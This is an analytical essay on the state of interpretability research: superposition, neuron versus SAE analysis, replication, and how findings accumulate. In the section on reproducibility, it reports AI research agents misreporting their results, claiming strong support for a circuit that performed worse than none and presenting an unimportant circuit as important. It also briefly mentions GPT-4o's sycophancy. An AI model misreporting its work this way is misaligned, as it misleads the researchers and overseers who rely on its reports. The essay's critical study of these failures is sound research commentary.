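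Researchers may also disagree about whether two studies have found the same circuit. In *Slouching Towards Interpretability*, CarolusRenniusVitellius (2026) began by trying to reconcile circuits with the way networks learn, and came to think that the real problem was how to distinguish one circuit from another.

Findings from newer tools have had less time to be tested, but a second tool has supported at least one of them. In 2025 Anthropic used attribution graphs to argue that Claude 3.5 Haiku chooses a rhyming word before it writes the line that ends with it. In 2026 a natural language autoencoder, which doesn't use the graphs' sparse latents, also indicated that Claude was planning to end a line with "rabbit". The same company did both studies and knew what to look for the second time, so a replication by outsiders would be stronger evidence.

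### The evidence for superposition

Superposition is the hardest case, because the argument for SAEs depends on it. Experiments on toy networks in 2022 established that a network can store more features than it has dimensions. The claim that real networks do this with their neurons is separate, and in October 2026 Cammarata argued that he and others had misread the original evidence for it. He helped find that evidence at OpenAI and now works at Goodfire. He calls his argument a working hypothesis.

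The evidence came from a circuit that Cammarata and Chris Olah found in InceptionV1 in 2019, in which a feature for cars appeared to spread into several neurons for dogs. They concluded that the network was storing "car" in a combination of dog neurons so that later neurons could recover it. Cammarata now says that no later neuron does, and that the circuit is a case of ordinary generalisation. He never saw another circuit of this kind and knows of no other published example.

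A well-known neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it responds to a V shape that both share.

Cammarata made the last layer of InceptionV1 readable by retraining the network with newer architectural features. He also ran a more revealing test, training versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. If superposition caused the odd mixtures in single neurons, smaller networks should pack more unrelated things into each neuron. Instead, their neurons responded to broader categories. A small network might have one neuron for cars, where a large one has several for different kinds of car.

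These experiments are good evidence against the 2019 reading of InceptionV1. But they rely on somebody judging whether two things are related, and people are good at finding connections once they look for them. Cammarata describes a language model neuron that at first detected "iy", then "diy", and then also responded to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". He calls this recursive generalisation. Someone who saw only the finished neuron might well call it polysemantic. Watching neurons develop during training is a good way to check such explanations, but it requires saved copies of the model from throughout training, which many developers don't release.

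### Two ways to count readable neurons

For language models, Cammarata's main figure comes from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B. In models with gated MLPs, a neuron's activation can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and he counts each sign separately, calling it a pole. He estimates that about 90 percent of poles have one main job, about 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent are not yet understood. In 2023, a project he started at OpenAI found only about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

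The two figures look like a fiftyfold improvement, but they measure different things:

| | 2023 project | 2026 audit |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2 XL | Qwen3-32B |
| What it counts | Neurons | Poles |
| What qualifies | An automatic description predicts the neuron's activity well enough | The activations appear to have one main job |
| Result | About 1.7% | About 90% |

Suppose a neuron is strongly positive on text about ships and strongly negative on text about tax law. We could count it as one neuron with two unrelated roles, or count its positive and negative poles as two units with one role each.

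The standard for success also differs. Cammarata describes a neuron for the Titanic whose weaker activations include stories of other voyages, steam engines and other technology of the period. "The Titanic" describes fairly well what the neuron mainly does but would poorly predict when it is weakly active, so the neuron could pass the 2026 standard and fail the 2023 one. From small samples, Cammarata estimates that about 97 percent of neurons aren't arbitrary mixtures if only strong activations are considered. He acknowledges that the figure depends on how many weak activations one includes and on what one regards as a single thing.

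These numbers don't show how much of the increase is due to better models, better tools or an easier standard. Scoring GPT-2 XL and Qwen3-32B by the same rule would help. Cammarata attaches little importance to a single score, and says he kept one because early reviewers felt lost without it.

### Tests on more models

The companion paper by Tigges and colleagues, published on 10 November, is more precise. It studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs (the experts). When the researchers kept only the strongest 7.8 percent of neuron activations in the chosen experts and set the rest to zero, the model's loss rose by 2.9 percent.

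AI agents then ran experiments on individual neurons and wrote short descriptions of them. Given a description, a judge model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95 percent accuracy. That test is fairly easy. A judge can pick out the passages that activate a Colorado neuron if the others are about cooking and football, but might struggle if the others were about Utah.

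Tigges and colleagues ran a harder test, similar to the one Leo Gao proposed for explanations of features. They ablated a neuron, then replaced its activity with values predicted from its description. Where the neuron was strongly active, this repaired 73 percent of the damage they considered repairable. This is better evidence than the first test, because a vague description wouldn't repair much. But Gao wanted explanations that work for a whole layer at once, and 73 percent per neuron may not be enough for that. The descriptions also let a model write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens.

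A 2.9 percent rise in loss is also more significant than it sounds, because a small change in loss can correspond to a large share of a model's training compute, as it did with OpenAI's largest SAE for GPT-4.

The sparsity result came from a single model. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the measurement on 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. The study fixed the permitted rise in loss at 2.9 percent and asked how many neurons each model had to keep for each token. In all four families of dense models, which don't use experts, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3 the share fell from 37.9 to 21.5 percent. But larger models have many more neurons, so the number they needed went up:

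| Family | Sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Part of the increase may come from how the study sets its limit. Larger models usually start with a lower loss, so a limit of 2.9 percent of that loss is stricter for them. This probably can't explain all of a twentyfold increase.

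The study also found reasons to be careful with the original 7.8 percent. Tigges and colleagues had left one expert untouched because it handles every token. When that expert's neurons are counted too, the model is still sparse, keeping about 18 percent of its neurons under their rule, or 12 percent if all neurons are selected from a single pool.

Another problem is that expert neurons may look selective because the router has already sorted the tokens. A neuron in an expert that mostly receives computer code will mostly respond to code. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with an ordinary clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. inneratom-ai has not yet run this check on the Goodfire model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token's identity.

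The title "LLMs are not already clean" goes further than these results, because a neuron can have one clear job even if a model needs 286,000 neurons for a single token. The study counts how many parts matter but doesn't test whether each part makes sense, which is what Cammarata's 90 percent figure is about. A separate labelling study is planned to test that figure.

### Understanding the parts and understanding the network

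*Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) summarises reactions to the essay that MIT Technology Review collected. Potts said the essay amounted to little more than a hunch and didn't make the underlying problems any easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on alignment theory, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of the inner workings of the best models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Neel Nanda called the work interesting, but not a significant update to the big picture.

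Potts's objection was fair in October, but the companion paper has since reported experiments on at least one language model, so "hunch" no longer describes all of the evidence. Hilton's figure can't be compared directly with Cammarata's, because someone could know what 90 percent of neurons respond to and still understand almost nothing about how they together produce a proof or a lie.

According to 商傳媒's *前OpenAI研究員發文震動AI界 主張神經網路可解釋性* (2026), Nanda said in The Atlantic that approximating what each neuron does is different from understanding the network. Similarly, someone who knew what every transistor in the 6502 microprocessor does would still have to work out how the chip runs Donkey Kong. Hundreds of thousands of neurons are involved in every token, and a complete list of what each one does would be a starting point for understanding the network.

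testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, weighs the results against one of the field's original aims, which was to anticipate harmful behaviour before it appears. Descriptions that work on ordinary text may not cover what a neuron does in a situation unlike any in the sample.

Cammarata accepts part of this, saying that some people took his claims too far and that it remains open how much combinations of neurons matter. His employer also has an interest in how people receive the work. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI has held talks with Goodfire about a possible acquisition or partnership, and that Sam Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's research. That interest is a reason to want replications by outsiders, some of which already exist.

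In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, which predates the essay, Arora, Wu and colleagues found that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis for circuits as SAE latents. Shone and Dunlap used a lens on a Llama model and also found neurons easier to interpret than their reputation suggested. Three groups have now reached a similar result with different tools and mostly different models. The claim that neurons are more useful than researchers thought therefore does better on the test of durability than the claim that networks don't use superposition.

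### Where compression might happen

*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* explains that polysemantic neurons and superposition are different things. Suppose a network has two neurons and two features, with directions (1, 1) and (1, −1). The directions are perpendicular, so the features don't interfere and there is no superposition. Yet both neurons respond to both features, which makes them polysemantic. Polysemantic neurons therefore don't prove that a network uses superposition. Superposition can also occur in other parts of a network even if the neurons examined each respond to only one feature.

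Linsefors (2026) argues in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* that language models compress features in the residual stream but not in their MLP neurons. Her claim applies to well-trained models that are close to full capacity, since a network with plenty of spare capacity doesn't need to compress anything.

One of her reasons is that the residual stream needs compression much more. In GPT-2 Small, for example, each of the 12 layers has 3,072 MLP neurons, and all 36,864 add their results to a residual stream of only 768 numbers. At most 768 directions in that stream can be at right angles to each other, so if even a small fraction of the neurons carry different information, their directions have to overlap.

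Her other reasons concern the difficulty of computing with overlapping features. Storing them causes some interference, but computing with them over several layers adds more noise at each step. *Circuits in superposition 2 now with less wrong math* studies this with many small circuits inside one larger network. If 100 circuits need 10 neurons each and the network has only 500, the circuits have to share neurons. The paper finds that the need to keep the noise smaller than the signal limits how much the network can compute. Linsefors thinks that correcting the errors would probably use more resources than it saved.

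Evidence for an apparent counterexample has also weakened. In one toy model, 50 neurons seemed to compute 100 separate ReLU functions. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* reports that the training targets contained an unintended mixture of the inputs. The model's advantage grew with the amount of mixing and disappeared without it.

Linsefors's last reason is that VPD, a Goodfire method that breaks a model's weights into separate parts, finds fewer active parts in the MLPs than there are neurons. If neurons were sharing many extra computations, we would expect more parts than neurons. But this argument is weaker than the one from noise because it depends on a single new method, which could be missing some parts.

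Not everyone agrees that neurons are cleanly interpretable. In August 2026, *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) still described them as polysemantic. But part of the paper's argument doesn't depend on this. Even if researchers had a perfect list of features, the connections between those features would run through the narrow residual stream, which would still produce interference weights. Anthropic had found many connections in Claude 3.5 Haiku that went unused across millions of tokens. Researchers who study neurons directly could face the same problem when they try to interpret the connections between them.

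Measuring superposition directly would help, but the available measures have their own assumptions. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* estimates how many features a network holds from the activity of an SAE's latents. Its estimate agrees well with the true number in toy models. In a large model, however, it assumes that latents are a reasonable stand-in for features, which is part of the dispute.

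The idea that networks can use superposition has lasted because anyone can retrain the toy networks and see it. The claim that superposition explains messy neurons in InceptionV1 has held up poorly. Counting directions gives a strong argument for superposition in the residual stream of language models without relying on SAEs, but it doesn't measure superposition directly.

### What this would mean for SAEs

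If Cammarata is right about language models, researchers can understand MLP activations by studying the neurons, without an SAE. The 2023 Anthropic study that started the rush to SAEs worked on these activations, so its premise would be the most in doubt. Transcoders would also be much less appealing if neurons already give sparse circuits, and researchers wouldn't have to train a new dictionary for every model.

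If Linsefors is right, neurons are enough inside the MLPs, but something still has to separate the overlapping features in the residual stream. SAEs trained on the residual stream, such as OpenAI's for GPT-4, would then have a sensible purpose, though absorption and disagreement between runs would still limit how well they separate those features. If the original hypothesis holds for the MLPs as well, these faults are technical problems in a method with the right goal.

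The practical results don't depend on who is right. The comparisons of SAEs with linear probes and prompting would stand even if superposition turned out to be everywhere. An SAE can suggest a good hypothesis about headlines whether or not its latents match the units a network uses. Hewitt's experiments are a problem for SAEs whoever is right, because a dictionary of directions can only be approximate if a direction's effect changes with its length or with what researchers add to it.

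### Whether other people can repeat the experiments

A finding can't outlast the method that produced it if nobody can reproduce it with that method. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) built an AI evaluator that reads an interpretability paper, runs its code, tries to reproduce the results and checks whether they hold in a new setting. Of the 30 pieces of research they tested it on, more than 90 percent had at least one reproducibility failure, and 80 percent had at least one coherence problem, such as a conclusion that didn't match the results.

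The first figure is weak evidence of a replication crisis in the published literature. Human researchers produced only 10 of the 30 pieces of research. An AI agent produced the other 20 for the study, half as replications of known results and half on open questions. The checklist was also strict. Code that repeated an earlier calculation could count as a failure, and so could an early error that the agent later fixed. A piece of research passed a check only if it passed in all three runs of the evaluator.

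The problems in the human work were mostly mundane. One repository lacked the code for two of its paper's experiments, and another contained a damaged file that wouldn't open. These faults stop other people from checking a result, but they don't show that it is wrong.

Some of the agents' failures were worse. In a replication of the IOI circuit, the agent's circuit kept −4.2 percent of the model's performance, which is worse than keeping none. The agent still wrote that its results "strongly" supported the hypothesis. Bai and colleagues suspect that it took the published answer from its training data. In another project, ablating the proposed circuit did 0.73 times as much damage as ablating random parts, but the agent still presented the circuit as important.

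Induction heads and the IOI circuit are both on the list of replication tasks, but an agent that has read the original papers can't rediscover them independently, so its replication is weaker evidence that the findings are durable. As agents take over more of this work, a field could collect many apparent confirmations that all go back to the same paper. Checking the code helps. Bai and colleagues' evaluator agreed with human experts more than 80 percent of the time when it could run experiments, but only about 45 percent when it couldn't. It caught 67 of the 87 problems people found, and 51 they missed.

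The humans were three of the paper's own researchers, with one assigned to each piece of work, so their agreement with the evaluator is weaker evidence than an outside panel's would be. Each evaluation took them 2.2 hours on average, and often more than 3 for a human-written project. Few reviewers have that much time for one paper, which may be why such problems get through review.

### Findings that changed how people build models

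When someone uses an interpretability finding to improve a model, the finding has to work even for people who don't care about the method. Potts gives several examples besides induction heads. In 2013, Zeiler and Fergus used a new way of visualising an image network to find the best ImageNet classifier of its time. The discovery of register tokens, extra tokens that a vision transformer can use as working space, led to better vision models. Potts also credits better ways to steer language models to causal abstraction, the theory behind the swapping experiments that test whether a network follows an algorithm.

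He also counts less formal analysis. Researchers studied attention sinks, which are tokens that attract a lot of attention regardless of their meaning, and made improvements as a result. Researchers also studied how transformers represent each token's position and found methods that helped models handle much longer texts. Building bigger models with the old method would not have been enough to do this.

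The list supports the view that interpretability produces useful knowledge, but only under a broad definition of interpretability. Model developers study attention for their own reasons and might have made several of these improvements if the field had never existed. Potts makes a good case that analysis helps people build models, but a weaker one for the particular methods interpretability researchers have adopted and dropped since 2023, because none of his examples comes from an SAE.

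He also acknowledged in August 2025 that he could not point to a success story in safety. When GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic, people noticed the problem from its behaviour, found the causes by informal analysis, and fixed them by changing its later training and system prompt. As far as the public knows, they did not use circuits or latents. Anthropic's work on test awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5 has since provided a better example, though it didn't need an SAE.

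### Accumulation or churn

The case that knowledge accumulates is strongest for ways of checking claims. Randomised controls exposed faulty saliency maps in 2018, and the same kind of control was useful again for probes and SAEs in 2025 and 2026. Researchers can apply such controls, and stronger baselines, to future methods too.

The return to neurons also fits this view. Researchers in 2026 went beyond the work of 2020 by using lenses to find out what a neuron adds to the output, agents to study thousands of neurons, and swapping experiments to test the results. Some of these tools came from years when few people were interested in neurons.

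The evidence of turnover is strongest in the choice of what to study. In about six years, the unit researchers preferred to study changed from neurons to SAE latents and transcoder latents, and some researchers have now gone back to neurons. Each change made much of the earlier detailed work harder to use. For example, a label for latent 4,012 of an SAE is little use to someone who no longer trusts SAEs, and it never applied to any other model.

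The history of the car and dog circuit is the most worrying part of this case. By Cammarata's account, an interpretation of this single circuit helped persuade much of the field that neurons were hopeless, and one of the circuit's discoverers took about seven years to correct it. His replacement explanation, recursive generalisation, first appeared in 2021, in a part of a paper that he says people forgot. If he is right, the field already had the better idea before it spent two years on SAEs. But he may be wrong, in which case many people have just accepted another appealing story. Before the companion paper had appeared, one researcher had already called his essay the most important AI paper of the year.

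The evidence so far suggests that knowledge of experimental practice and of a few specific mechanisms, such as induction heads, accumulates, while theories about what networks are made of keep being replaced. This isn't unusual for a young science, but it affects what people can safely rely on. A safety team can trust a probe that has passed good tests on new data, even if the linear representation hypothesis turns out to be false. It can't yet rely on a complete list of a model's features to rule out dangerous behaviour, because researchers still disagree about which units belong on the list.
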